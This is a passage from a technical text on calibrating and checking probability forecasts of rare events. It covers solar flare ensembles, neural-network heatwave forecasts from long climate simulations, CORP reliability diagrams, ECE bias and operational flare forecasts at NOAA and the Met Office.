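The paper does not explain the difference, but the choice of calibration data is a likely reason. The team fitted the bins on the training and validation days together. A network that has partly memorised its training images gives unusually high scores to the flare days among them, so flares follow high scores more often in the calibration data than they will on new days. Augmentation makes memorising harder, which makes the scores on training days more like those on new days. Platt had kept calibration cases out of training to avoid this problem.

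### Averaging four flare forecasting systems

Guerra, Pulkkinen and Uritsky (2015), in *Ensemble Forecasting of Major Solar Flares*, built an ensemble from existing systems instead of copies of one model. They combined three automated systems, called MAG4, ASSA and ASAP, with the forecasts that NOAA's staff issue. For M-class flares within 24 hours, the results were:

| Forecast | Reliability term | Resolution | BSS |
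|---|---|---|---|
| MAG4 | 0.049 | 0.033 | −0.08 |
| ASSA | 0.031 | 0.040 | 0.05 |
| ASAP | 0.027 | 0.019 | −0.04 |
| NOAA | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.09 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.008 | 0.030 | 0.11 |

The average had the best BSS of the five because it was better calibrated, although three of its members had higher resolution. Perfect recalibration would raise the BSS to 0.15 for the average, 0.18 for NOAA and 0.19 for ASSA. In this sample, recalibrating one good system would have helped more than averaging all four. The evidence is thin because the 3,120 hourly forecasts cover only 13 active regions, all chosen because they had produced major flares.

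Guerra and colleagues also weighted the members according to their past performance. The two weighted versions had Brier skill scores of 0.107 and 0.113 for M-class flares, compared with 0.110 for equal weights, so the weighting made no real difference.

The regions produced only eight X-class flares. In forecasting this class, the equal average had a BSS of −0.06, which is worse than the base rate. ASAP, which made up a quarter of the average, was so badly calibrated that its own BSS was −0.95. When one member is this far off, it makes sense to recalibrate it before averaging and then recalibrate the average, although eight flares are too few to fit either recalibration map.

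## Heatwaves in a simulated climate: transfer learning and thousands of years of data

Weather records contain few extreme heatwaves, whereas the solar record contained thousands of large flares. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (Miloshevich, Cozian and colleagues, 2023) points out that the 2003 heatwave in western Europe, which killed about 70,000 people, and the 2010 heatwave in Russia, which killed about 100,000, had no precedent in the historical record. Reanalyses, which reconstruct past weather by combining observations with a weather model, cover about 80 years. A climate model can simulate thousands of years and produce thousands of heatwaves, although these are only as realistic as the model.

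Two studies by a group in Lyon used PlaSim, a climate model that runs about 100 times faster than the leading ones because it simplifies processes such as clouds and soil moisture. The group fixed the climate at roughly that of the 1990s. They defined a heatwave as a 14-day period in which the temperature over France averaged far above normal for the season. Their main definition used a threshold of about 2.75 °C above normal, and 5% of summer days began a period that exceeded it.

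### Why a perfect learner would still give probabilities

Miloshevich and colleagues argue that forecasting heatwaves differs from recognizing cats in photographs, where a network could in principle always be right. The atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny differences today can decide whether a heatwave starts in ten days, and nobody can measure today's atmosphere exactly. The network also receives only a few maps, and nearly identical maps can precede different outcomes. Even a network that made the best possible use of the maps would therefore give many days a heatwave probability well away from 0 and 1.

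Researchers who study rare events call this probability the committor function. In its general form it concerns two sets of states, A and B:

q(x) = P( the system reaches B before A, given that it is now in state x ).

In chemistry, x is an arrangement of atoms, A is the starting materials and B is the products. For heatwaves, x is today's maps and q(x) is the probability that a heatwave starts a given number of days later. A forecast equal to q(x) is calibrated, and no other forecast from the same maps has a better expected Brier or logarithmic score.

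One way to estimate q(x) is to start n simulations from state x and count how many end in the event. *Approximating committor functions* (Pigeon, Stoltz and Lelièvre, 2026) shows that for small q the relative error of this estimate is about √(1/(nq)). Estimating a 1% probability to within a tenth of its value therefore takes about 10,000 simulations for each state. Counting works when a few numbers describe the state. *AI Emulation of Stochastic Sudden Stratospheric Warming with Interpretable Latent Structure* (2026) uses a million-day simulation of a simple model to study the polar vortex, the ring of winds high above the pole. For each combination of wind speed and heat flux, it counts how often a weakened vortex collapses before it recovers. Weather maps have thousands of pixels, so the Lyon group trained a neural network instead. The network learns from one outcome per day and relies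 on similar maps having similar probabilities.

### From moderate to extreme heatwaves

In the earlier study, *Deep Learning-based Extreme Heatwave Forecast*, Jacques-Dumas, Ragone and colleagues (2021) trained and tested a convolutional network on 1,000 simulated years. Its inputs were maps of surface temperature and of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hPa, which shows areas of high and low pressure. They trained on 900 years, tested on the other 100, and repeated this 40 times with different splits.

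They forecast three events: the hottest 5%, 2.5% and 1.25% of periods. For the 5% event, the network started from random weights. For the 2.5% event, it started from the weights learned for the 5% event, and for the 1.25% event from those learned for the 2.5% event. The team also undersampled the other days until there were two for every heatwave day. For forecasts made on the day the period began, the results were:

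| Event | Starting weights | Detection rate | False detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest 2.5% | Random | 38% | 7.7% |
| Hottest 2.5% | Transferred | 64% | 4.4% |
| Hottest 1.25% | Random | 15% | 4.7% |
| Hottest 1.25% | Transferred | 59% | 2.7% |

Transfer learning raised one rate and lowered the other, whereas lowering the threshold would have raised both. Transfer learning therefore made the network better at telling heatwave days from other days.

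The team's main score was the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between yes-or-no forecasts and outcomes. (Its square is Doolittle's measure for Finley's tornado forecasts.) For the 1.25% event, transfer learning raised the coefficient from 0.29 to 0.35. The rates in the table imply a much larger gain, from about 0.05 to 0.34. The difference is probably because the published 0.29 averages each run's best result from ten rounds of training, which overstates the skill of the network that started from random weights.

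The gain also depended on the undersampling. For the 1.25% event, the Matthews correlations were:

| Other days per heatwave day in training | Random start | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 79 (no undersampling) | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.34 |

Transfer helped only when the team had discarded most of the other days. The gain between the best results in each column, 0.31 and 0.35, is 0.04, which is smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

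The Matthews correlation is calculated from yes-or-no predictions at one threshold, and undersampling changes the probability that threshold corresponds to. If the threshold is an output of 50%, the odds correction turns this into a true probability of 50% without undersampling, 11% with ten other days per heatwave day, and 2.4% with two. Some of the differences between rows may therefore come from the threshold rather than from what the network learned. A clearer benefit of transfer was faster training, which took one round instead of five to ten.

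### Eight thousand years, scored as probabilities

Miloshevich and colleagues extended the simulation to 8,000 years, added soil moisture over France as an input, and judged the network's probabilities instead of its decisions. They kept a tenth of the non-heatwave days for training and applied the odds correction to the outputs. Their skill score is the logarithmic counterpart of the BSS:

skill = 1 − L / ( −b ln b − (1 − b) ln(1 − b) ),

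where L is the forecast's average logarithmic penalty and b is the base rate. The denominator is the average penalty for always stating the base rate, 0.199 when b is 5%. The team split the data by year into ten parts and tested on each in turn, so no summer appeared in both the training and the test data.

The corrected network scored the same, within the margin of error, as a network trained on all the days. This is good evidence that the correction worked, because a wrong base rate lowers the score sharply. A network that had learned only the base rate from the undersampled data would forecast a probability of 34% every day instead of 5%, and its skill would be −1.29.

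On the day the period began, the pressure map alone had a skill of 0.26 and soil moisture alone 0.18. Together they reached 0.445, almost exactly the sum. Adding the temperature map gave 0.455, a gain no larger than the margin of error. The curves that the team fitted to its results give the following skill at longer lead times:

| Days ahead | Pressure map | Pressure map and soil moisture |
|---|---|---|
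| 0 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 15 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

Pressure patterns last only days, so they quickly lose their value for forecasting. Soil moisture changes over weeks or months, and dry ground stays hotter because little water evaporates from it. More than about four days ahead, soil moisture alone is a better predictor than the pressure map.

### How many years the network needs

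When the team trained the same network on 800 years of data instead of 7,200, skill fell by up to about 10%. With 100 years, skill almost halved, and the network did not properly learn the lasting effect of soil moisture. Extending the pressure map from the North Atlantic and Europe to the whole northern hemisphere raised skill by up to 10% with 7,200 years of data but lowered it with 100. Miloshevich and colleagues conclude that networks trained on reanalysis alone have far too little data.

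That conclusion depends partly on the type of model. Mascolo, Lovo and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Framework and Optimal Projection of Weather Fields*, applied a much simpler method to the same 8,000 years. They assume that the average temperature anomaly over the coming two weeks follows a bell curve, centred on a weighted sum m(x) of today's map values and with a constant spread σ. The probability of exceeding a threshold a is then the area of the curve above it:

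P(event | x) = ½ erfc( (a − m(x)) / (σ√2) ).

Suppose σ is 1.1 °C and the method predicts an anomaly of 1.5 °C from the maps. The probability of exceeding 2.76 °C, the threshold for the 5% event, is then 12.6%, and the probability of exceeding 3.91 °C, the threshold for a 1% event, is 1.4%. The weights come from every summer day in the data, including ordinary ones, so the method can give a probability even for heat that has never occurred. It replaces transfer from moderate to extreme heatwaves with a formula, but its probabilities for extremes are accurate only to the extent that the bell curve's tail matches the true distribution.

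With the full data, the formula had a skill of 0.455 and the network 0.465. Mascolo and colleagues still obtained 0.43 from the formula with 450 years of data, and 0.39 with 180 years. The network had lower skill than the formula below about 1,000 years, partly because the team had tuned the network's settings for the longest data. After retuning, the network had higher skill than the formula with 450 years, but lower skill with 200 or fewer.

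The likely reason is that the network has roughly a million parameters, while the formula has a few thousand. Mascolo and colleagues count at least one heatwave in 2,627 of the 8,000 summers, or about one in three, so a hundred years contain some 33 heatwave summers. Those summers include about 385 heatwave days, but most of the days belong to the same few hot spells.

Some rare events need less data. *The prediction of extreme uncertainty-production events in three-dimensional Navier-Stokes turbulence* (2026) repeats the test with a committor for turbulent flow and reports that the committor's Brier score levelled off as the training data grew.

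### Logarithmic or Brier score for rare events

Miloshevich and colleagues prefer the logarithmic score partly because the network already minimises it in training. They also cite Benedetti's argument that a score should depend only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The Brier score fails this requirement when there are three or more possible outcomes, but it meets it here because, with two outcomes, the probability of one fixes that of the other.

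Their better argument is that the logarithmic score is more sensitive to small probabilities. This can be tested with an event whose true probability is always 1%. The table gives the expected extra penalty for stating something else, as a share of the penalty for stating 1%:

| Stated probability | Extra Brier penalty | Extra logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 25% |
| 1.9% | 0.8% | 5% |
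| 10% | 82% | 127% |

If the true probability is 1%, a forecast of 0.1% leaves users with cost–loss ratios between 0.1% and 1% without protection they should have bought, yet the Brier score hardly changes. The Brier score also penalises forecasts of 0.1% and 1.9% equally, because both are 0.9 percentage points from the truth. The logarithmic score penalises 0.1%, a tenfold understatement, about five times as heavily as 1.9%, which is nearly double the true probability.

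The logarithmic score's practical advantage is smaller than the table suggests, because it also varies more from case to case. The difference between stating 0.1% and 1% reaches twice its standard error after about 1,070 cases with the logarithmic score and 1,960 with the Brier score. The logarithmic score therefore still needs about 45% fewer cases, which matters when events are years apart.

The argument against the logarithmic score is that a single day can decide the result. If a heatwave follows a forecast of 0%, the penalty is infinite. If it follows a forecast of one in a million, the penalty is 13.8, a quarter of the total of 56 from forecasting the base rate of a 1% event every day for 1,000 days. That is also twice the penalty after a forecast of 0.1%, although every user with a cost–loss ratio above 0.1% would have made the same decision after either forecast. For these users,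 the extra penalty doesn't reflect any difference in the forecasts' value.

The choice of score can reverse a comparison. In *CalArena*, isotonic regression improved the Brier score but worsened the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score seems the better choice for networks like this one, whose outputs never reach 0. For methods that can output 0%, a forecaster should set a minimum probability before seeing the test results and publish it with the score, because the score depends on it.

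### What transfer changes, and resetting the base rate

Miloshevich and colleagues also started the network for each lead time from the weights of the network for a lead time one day shorter. Training then took about 5 rounds instead of 40 or more. The forecasts for a given date also became steadier, with the standard deviation of their day-to-day changes falling from 0.038 to 0.026, but their skill did not change. If the lost fluctuations were random noise, removing them would raise the BSS by less than 0.01, too little to notice.

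A proper score depends on both ranking and calibration, so an unchanged score suggests that transfer changed neither much. The 2021 results show better ranking, at least with heavy undersampling, but the Matthews correlation does not measure calibration, so they leave open whether it improved. The simplest explanation for both studies is that transfer makes up for missing data. It helped with the rarest heatwaves when there were 900 years of data and made no difference with 7,200. Pretraining on magnetic flux also gave only a marginal gain for solar flares.

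The odds correction must be recomputed after transfer because the base rate changes with the event. In the 2021 study, a third of the training days were heatwave days at all three levels, although the true base rates were 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%. The correction turns an output of 50% into 9.1%, 4.8% and 2.4% respectively. A developer who transferred the 5% event's correction to the 1.25% event along with the weights would overstate the odds of the rarer event by a factor of four.

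Without undersampling, the network starts with outputs that reflect odds of 1 to 19 and has to learn odds of 1 to 79, which a single round of training may not fully achieve. Subtracting ln(79/19), or 1.42, from its log odds before the new training would start it near the right level.

### From simulation to observation

Both Lyon studies suggest training on the long simulation next, then continuing on reanalysis. Recent work has done only part of this. *Probabilistic storyline attribution using machine learning* (2026), which estimates how much a changed climate alters the probability of a heatwave, still lists this approach as a possible strategy. *An Interpretable Latent Space reveals changing dynamics of European heatwaves* (2025) trains a network on climate simulations to compress and reconstruct heatwave weather maps. The network works about as well on reanalysis as on simulated maps,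 without further training. *Less is more* (2026) describes a model that adds local detail to coarse temperature maps and adapts to a new city with 32 samples. The paper checks the result against weather stations during the June 2021 heatwave in western Canada. These tests measure reconstruction error and average temperature error, not the calibration of a probability.

The alternative is to learn from reanalysis alone. Mascolo and colleagues found that their formula beat neural networks in that setting, as expected with so few years of data. In *Quantifying atmospheric and land drivers of hot temperature extremes*, Garcia Mesa, Palma and colleagues (2026) trained networks on data from 1950 to 2013 for an easier event, single days in roughly the hottest 10%, at six places in Europe and North Africa. They wanted to measure the influence of pressure patterns, soil moisture and carbon dioxide.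 Because they gave hot days extra weight in training, anyone who wanted to use the outputs as probabilities would first have to correct for that weighting.

A network transferred from PlaSim would need a new base rate too, because the simulation has no warming trend. Multiplying the odds by one constant would be only approximately right, because the correct factor varies from day to day. For example, suppose warming adds 0.5 °C to every two-week average. Under the bell curve with a spread of 1.1 °C, the probability of exceeding 2.76 °C then rises from 0.6% to 2.0% on a day when the maps point to an anomaly of 0 °C, which multiplies the odds by 3.3. On a day when they point to 2 °C, it rises from 24% to 41%, which multiplies the odds by only 2.1. PlaSim also treats soil as a single layer that fills and empties like a bucket, so the network may have learned an effect of soil moisture that is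 too strong or too weak for real ground.

Settling these questions would require observed heatwaves, and there are few of them. At the simulated rate, 80 years would contain about 26 summers with a heatwave, enough to estimate the share of such summers only to within about a third of its value. That is enough to correct the overall level of the probabilities, but hardly enough to check high and low probabilities separately.

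## Rain forecasts in Niger: drawing a reliability diagram that can be trusted

A reliability diagram checks high and low probabilities separately, but with few cases its shape can depend heavily on the choice of bins. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) demonstrated this with rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, on the 92 days from July to September 2016. They compared four forecasts made 24 hours ahead. ENS is the European weather centre's ensemble of 52 simulations, and its probability of rain is the share of simulations with rain. EMOS is a statistical correction of ENS. EPC, or extended probabilistic climatology, is a reference forecast based on past rainfall, and Logistic is a statistical forecast learned purely from data.

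### Nine, ten or eleven bins

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan sorted the same 92 EMOS forecasts into 9, 10 and 11 bins of equal width and got three very different diagrams. One of them has an upward spike caused by a bin with few forecasts.

With ten bins, the average bin holds about nine days. If the true chance of rain on nine days is 40%, the observed frequency has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Changing the number of bins also changes which days are grouped together. A 28% forecast falls into the third of nine or ten bins, but the fourth of eleven.

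Bins with equal numbers of forecasts reduce the problem but don't remove it, because several days at a boundary can have the same forecast. The instability also affects the reliability and resolution terms calculated from the bins. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) quotes another team's warning that the choice of bins "enables the analyst to fudge results".

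### How CORP draws the diagram

The 2021 paper proposes a method called CORP, which uses the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm to choose the bins. The forecaster applies the algorithm to the forecasts instead of to a classifier's scores. The resulting frequency of rain never decreases as the forecast probability increases. To draw the diagram, the forecaster plots these frequencies against the original forecasts and joins the points.

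Each flat stretch of the curve is a bin. For ENS, one bin covers forecasts of 17% to 38% (9 to 20 of the 52 simulations), and it rained on 12.5% of the days with those forecasts. The next bin covers forecasts of 40% to 81%, and it rained on 48% of those days. Most of these forecasts were therefore too high.

Here the forecaster fits the curve to the test cases because the aim is only to diagnose the forecasts, as Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2023) explain in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*. Recalibration would need separate data.

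No other choice of bins with non-decreasing frequencies scores better on the same cases, under any proper scoring rule. In simulations, CORP's curve was also closer to the true curve than the binned diagrams at every sample size, except when the true curve was nearly flat, where a few wide bins did slightly better.

CORP assumes that a higher forecast never means a lower chance of the event. If rain really were less frequent after forecasts of 60% than after forecasts of 40%, it would draw a flat stretch instead of a dip. Halving the typical error of the curve takes about eight times as many cases when nearly every forecast has its own value, but only four times as many when the forecaster uses a few fixed values.

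### Consistency bands and confidence bands

Even a calibrated forecast has a curve that departs from the diagonal by chance, and a consistency band shows how far. To build the band, the forecaster keeps the 92 forecasts, simulates an outcome for each day using its forecast probability, and runs CORP on the forecasts and simulated outcomes. After many repetitions, the middle 90% of the curves' heights at each forecast value form the band, which lies around the diagonal. If the real curve leaves the band, chance is a poor explanation for the departure.

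A confidence band instead shows where the true curve probably lies. The procedure is the same except that the imaginary outcomes follow the frequencies CORP estimated, so the band lies around the estimated curve. The 2021 paper's software uses this simulation for up to 1,000 forecasts and can use large-sample formulas for consistency bands beyond that.

Both kinds of band hold at each forecast value separately, so a calibrated forecast will leave a 90% band somewhere more than 10% of the time. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022), in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, construct a band that holds everywhere at once. For every run of neighbouring forecasts, they compute an upper and a lower limit for the event frequency. Because the true curve never falls, the upper limit also applies to all forecasts below the run, and the lower limit to all above it. The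 band uses the tightest limits at each point.

With 20 different forecast values there are 210 runs and 420 limits, so for all the limits to hold together with 95% confidence, each may fail with a probability of only 0.05/420. For a run of 1,000 cases with ten events, that widens the interval from 0.5–1.8% to about 0.2–2.7%. The paper recommends at least 5,000 cases. But a forecaster can use the resulting band to show that a forecast is close to calibrated, whereas passing an ordinary test only means that no error was found.

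### Miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty

CORP also splits the score into three parts. Let S be the average score of the original forecasts, S_C the score after replacing each forecast with its CORP frequency, and S_R the score of always stating the base rate. Then

miscalibration = S − S_C, discrimination = S_R − S_C, uncertainty = S_R,

and S equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. For the Niamey forecasts, the Brier score splits as follows. The last column follows from the others:

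| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | BSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 | −0.09 |
| EPC | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 | 0.04 |
| EMOS | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 | 0.05 |
| Logistic | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 | 0.16 |

ENS has the worst score but the second-best discrimination. The correction that produced EMOS removed most of the miscalibration but also some of the discrimination. Replacing the ENS forecasts with their CORP frequencies would raise the BSS to 0.18, above Logistic's 0.16, but the 0.18 is too optimistic because the CORP curve was fitted to the same 92 days.

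Chance inflates both components, and the amount is easy to estimate. If n different forecasts have nothing to do with the rain, their discrimination is on average the uncertainty times

(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / (n − 1),

which for 92 days gives 0.011. By a similar calculation, calibrated forecasts that all lie very close to the base rate have an average miscalibration of 0.014. The 0.017 and 0.018 of Logistic and EMOS are therefore hardly evidence of miscalibration, while the 0.066 of ENS is.

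The CORP components equal the classical reliability and resolution terms when each forecast value has its own bin and the observed frequency never falls as the forecast rises. This holds for the 1,000 days with forecasts of 1% and 10%, so CORP gives the same reliability of 0.000041 and resolution of 0.001111. The two methods differ most when every forecast has a different value. Each classical bin then contains one case, with an observed frequency of 0% or 100%, so the reliability term equals the Brier score and the resolution term equals the uncertainty, whatever the forecasts were. Grouping different values into bins avoids this, but the three classical terms then no longer combine to give the exact Brier score.

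CORP's split also works for other proper scores. With the logarithmic score, one of four solar flare forecasts in the 2023 paper has infinite miscalibration, because it gave a probability of zero to an outcome that then occurred.

### How many forecasts a rare event needs

An uncertainty of 0.244 means that it rained in Niamey on either 39 or 53 of the 92 days, so the event was not rare. Suppose instead that all 92 forecasts had been 1%. The chance of seeing no events would be 40% if the forecasts were right and 16% if the true probability were 2%, so seeing none would barely help distinguish the two.

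Separating 1% from 2% with a 5% chance of error either way takes about 1,550 cases, as with repeated answers from a language model. A more usual test allows a 5% chance of rejecting a correct forecast and a 20% chance of missing a wrong one. For a stated probability p and a true probability q, it needs

n = ( (1.96 √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(q(1 − q))) / (q − p) )².

| Stated probability | True probability | Forecasts needed |
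|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 86 |
| 1% | 2% | 980 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 9,900 |

In each row, we would expect nine or ten events if the forecast were correct. A forecaster can therefore use 10/p to estimate how many cases are needed to detect a doubling. If a daily forecast is 1% on only one day in ten, collecting 980 of these 1% forecasts takes 27 years.

The highest forecast probabilities often can't be checked. *Using Machine Learning to Calibrate Storm-Scale Probabilistic Guidance of Severe Weather Hazards* (2020) describes models of severe storms that forecast higher probabilities too rarely to judge whether those probabilities were reliable.

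The CORP diagram starts with a flat stretch at 0% that lasts until the lowest forecast that was followed by an event. The forecasts in this stretch look too high, but the consistency band usually reaches zero there too, so the stretch is not evidence that they are.

### An ECE that a forecast of 0% can beat

A constant forecast of 0% puts all cases in one bin, with an average forecast of 0 and an observed frequency equal to the base rate b. The expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore |b − 0| = b. For an event with a base rate of 1%, this useless forecast has an ECE of 0.01, which many readers would take for excellent calibration.

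A calibrated forecast can have a higher ECE than a forecast of 0% every time. Suppose a forecaster correctly states the probabilities of 1,000 cases, all very close to 1%. With ten equally filled bins, each bin contains one event on average, but often none or two, and the average ECE is 0.0073. With 20 bins, the average ECE is 0.0121, which is higher than that of the constant 0% forecast.

The cause is that ECE adds up the sizes of the gaps, so chance errors in opposite directions do not cancel. For a bin with n forecasts near p, the average chance gap is about

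0.8 √( p(1 − p) / n ),

unless the bin expects very few events. Twice as many bins means half as many forecasts in each, which raises the ECE of a calibrated forecast by about 40%.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the effect by simulating a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 cases and 15 bins of equal width. The calibration error came out well above zero. They found the bias to be worst for perfectly calibrated models, and smaller with equally filled bins. It can also lead to the wrong choice of recalibration method. For ten real classifiers, the usual measure picked the best of three methods only three times, while a version that chooses the number of bins automatically picked it seven times. (They squared the gaps, which gives large errors more weight than the usual ECE does.)

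*V-ECE* (2026) instead learns a recalibration function on one part of the data and measures how much it improves the forecasts on another. A badly learned function can then only make the estimated error too small. The 2023 paper by Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues recommends replacing ECE with CORP's miscalibration component, which doesn't require choosing bins but is still above zero by chance, as the Niamey figures show.

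ECE has another weakness for rare events because it weights each bin by its number of forecasts, and nearly all forecasts of rare events are low. In *Probability calibration for precipitation nowcasting*, Kurki, Cabrera and Karanko (2025) tested rain forecasts for the next four hours and gave all 20 bins equal weight, arguing that dry cases would otherwise dominate the result. By this measure, temperature scaling did not help, but a method that reduced confidence only in the forecasts it flagged as likely mistakes cut calibration error by 23%.

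Weighting the bins equally is reasonable with as much data as they had, 47,000 maps of 64 by 64 pixels, but in a small test a single forecast can distort the result. If 999 forecasts are in the lowest bin and one is 60%, that one forecast is off by at least 40 points whatever happens, and its bin counts for half of the result. For its reliability diagrams, *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) uses bins that hold roughly equal numbers of forecasts but are never wider than ten percentage points. Without that limit, the few high forecasts would all end up in one very wide bin.

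### A flare forecast with an ECE of 0.023

*SHAPE*, the flare model that did no better than persistence, had an ECE of 0.023, computed with ten equal-width bins, in its backtest on 100 days. The paper calls its probabilities well calibrated. The formula for the chance gap gives the ECE that a perfectly calibrated forecast would get on the same number of cases.

For calibrated forecasts, the average of p(1 − p) equals the expected Brier score, which was 0.197 in the backtest. If all 100 forecasts were in one bin, the average ECE would be 0.8 × √(0.197/100), or 0.035. Spreading them evenly over more bins raises it:

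| Bins in use | Average ECE if perfectly calibrated | Chance of 0.023 or less |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.035 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.050 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.061 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.079 | 0.5% |

The published ECE is therefore lower than perfect calibration would usually produce. The forecasts cannot all have been in one bin, because a calibrated forecast with a BSS of 0.16 must vary by about 20 percentage points around its average. Luck probably played a part. The ECE is not evidence against the model, but 100 cases are too few to show that the model is calibrated to within two percentage points.

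We can also learn little about rare events from the backtest. Always forecasting the base rate gave a Brier score of 0.235, so flares of class M or above occurred on either about 38% or about 62% of the days. The share is so high because the data exclude days without a flare of at least class C. Users can't know in advance whether tomorrow will have a flare of at least class C, so to get the probability of a flare of class M or above tomorrow, they would have to multiply the forecast by the probability of at least a C-class flare.

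### When successive cases are related

The usual bands assume that the cases are independent. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) notes that weather forecasts clearly violate this assumption, and quotes a textbook's concern that the resulting intervals "are possibly too narrow". If the errors on neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further day, 92 days carry about as much information as 31 independent ones, so the band should be about 1.7 times as wide.

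Rain that comes in spells does not always cause this problem. *Uniform reliability tests for forecasting systems with small lead time* (Bröcker, 2020) considers forecasts that look only one step ahead, so the forecaster knows every earlier outcome. If each forecast makes full use of that knowledge, yesterday's error does not help predict today's, and the errors are uncorrelated even when the weather is not. A forecast that ignores recent weather can have correlated errors. For example, a forecast that gives the base rate every day is calibrated, but its errors keep the same sign throughout a wet spell. The condition that every earlier outcome is known also fails when forecast periods overlap, as with hourly forecasts of flares in the next 24 hours.

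For one-step forecasts, Bröcker offers a test without bins. It sorts the cases from lowest to highest forecast, keeps a running total of outcome minus forecast, and takes the total furthest from zero, ignoring its sign. It then divides this by the square root of the sum of p(1 − p) over all cases, where p is the forecast probability. For calibrated forecasts in a large sample, the result exceeds 2.24 only 5% of the time.

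On the 1,000 days, the 900 forecasts of 1% predicted nine events and eight happened, so the running total is −1. The 100 forecasts of 10% predicted ten events and twelve happened, which brings the total to +1. The largest total in absolute value is 1. Dividing it by the square root, 4.2, gives 0.24, so the test shows no sign of miscalibration.

When the condition fails, a forecaster can resample whole blocks of consecutive days, which preserves the dependence within each block. Loveday and colleagues did this for Australian thunderstorm forecasts, setting the block length to the square root of the number of days in the record, which is nine or ten days for a 90-day summer. They also grouped neighbouring places into blocks, because one storm can affect several of them.

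The blocks must be much shorter than the record. *SHAPE* used 30-day blocks on a 100-day record, which has room for only three separate blocks, and reported a 95% interval of 0.32 to 0.38 for its Peirce skill score. Even if the days were independent, the interval would have to extend at least 0.12 on either side of the score, about four times as far as the reported interval does.

### Small probabilities on a logarithmic axis

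On a diagram 15 centimetres wide with linear axes, forecasts of 1% and 2% are 1.5 millimetres apart. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, who studied predictions of low birth weight, added an enlarged panel for probabilities below 10%. If both axes are instead logarithmic and run from 0.1% to 100%, the gap between 1% and 2% grows to 1.5 centimetres, and a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two is the same distance from the diagonal whatever its probability.

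A frequency of 0% cannot be plotted on a logarithmic axis, but the forecaster can plot an upper limit instead. If no events occurred in n independent cases, the upper limit with 95% confidence is about 3/n, or 1% for 300 cases. The histogram of forecasts also needs a logarithmic scale for its counts, or the bars for the few high forecasts will be too short to see next to those for the thousands of low ones.

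### A checking procedure

1. Set aside cases that played no part in training, recalibration or the choice of model. Before looking at the results, fix any bins, the block length and the lowest probability that the forecast may state.
2. Add up all the forecast probabilities and compare the sum with the number of events. For independent cases, the difference should seldom exceed twice the square root of the sum of p(1 − p). On the 1,000 days, the sum is 19, the number of events is 20 and the limit is about 8. This check comes early because it needs the fewest events and catches the large errors that rebalanced training data cause.
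3. Draw the CORP diagram with a histogram of the forecasts, on logarithmic axes if most of them are below 10%.
4. Add a consistency band if the cases are independent, or if each forecast looks one step ahead and uses all earlier outcomes. Otherwise, resample blocks and draw a confidence band.
5. Split the Brier score and the logarithmic score into their three components. Compare the miscalibration with its average in simulations where the forecasts are correct.
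6. If readers expect an ECE, give it together with the average ECE from the same simulations and with the base rate, which is what a constant forecast of 0% would score.
7. For each range of forecasts, add up the probabilities to get the expected number of events. Where it is below about ten, report that the data could easily miss an error of a factor of two.

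## The official US solar flare forecast, 1998–2024: calibration in operation

NOAA's Space Weather Prediction Center (SWPC) issues the official US flare forecast. It gives the probability of an M-class flare and of an X-class flare on each of the next three days, and its archive goes back to 1996. That is long enough to check even X-class forecasts, although those flares occur on only about ten days a year.

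### From a sunspot class to a probability

*A Comparison of Flare Forecasting Methods. II* (Leka, Park and colleagues, 2019) describes how SWPC makes the forecast. Forecasters assign each sunspot group a McIntosh class, a three-letter code for its size and structure, and look up how often groups of that class have flared. They then raise or lower the probability based on how the group is changing, its recent flares and their own experience. Finally, they combine the groups' probabilities into one for the whole Sun, and may adjust it again if an active group has just rotated out of view or is about to return.

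The look-up converts classes to probabilities in the same way as replacing Finley's yes with 28%, but it has dozens of classes instead of two answers. It has the same weaknesses, since all sunspot groups in a class get the same probability and the frequencies come from earlier years, when the Sun may have been more active. Forecasters can then assign different probabilities to groups in the same class, which recalibration cannot do.

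The UK Met Office forecasts flares in much the same way. Murray, Bingham and colleagues (2017) measured what the forecasters' adjustments add in *Flare forecasting at the Met Office Space Weather Operations Centre*. If a sunspot class has produced an average of μ flares a day, the chance of at least one in 24 hours is 1 − e^(−μ). On 18 April 2016, the two sunspot groups on the Sun had M-class flare probabilities of 34% and 12%, so the chance of at least one M-class flare from either group was 1 − 0.66 × 0.88, or 42%. The larger group had produced a strong flare that night but was decaying, and the forecaster issued 30%.

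Murray and colleagues compared 1,489 such pairs of forecasts from July 2015 to July 2016. An M-class flare followed 9.5% of them:

| Forecast | Reliability term | Resolution | BSS | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class frequencies | 0.021 | 0.017 | −0.05 | 0.83 |
| After human editing | 0.002 | 0.028 | 0.30 | 0.92 |

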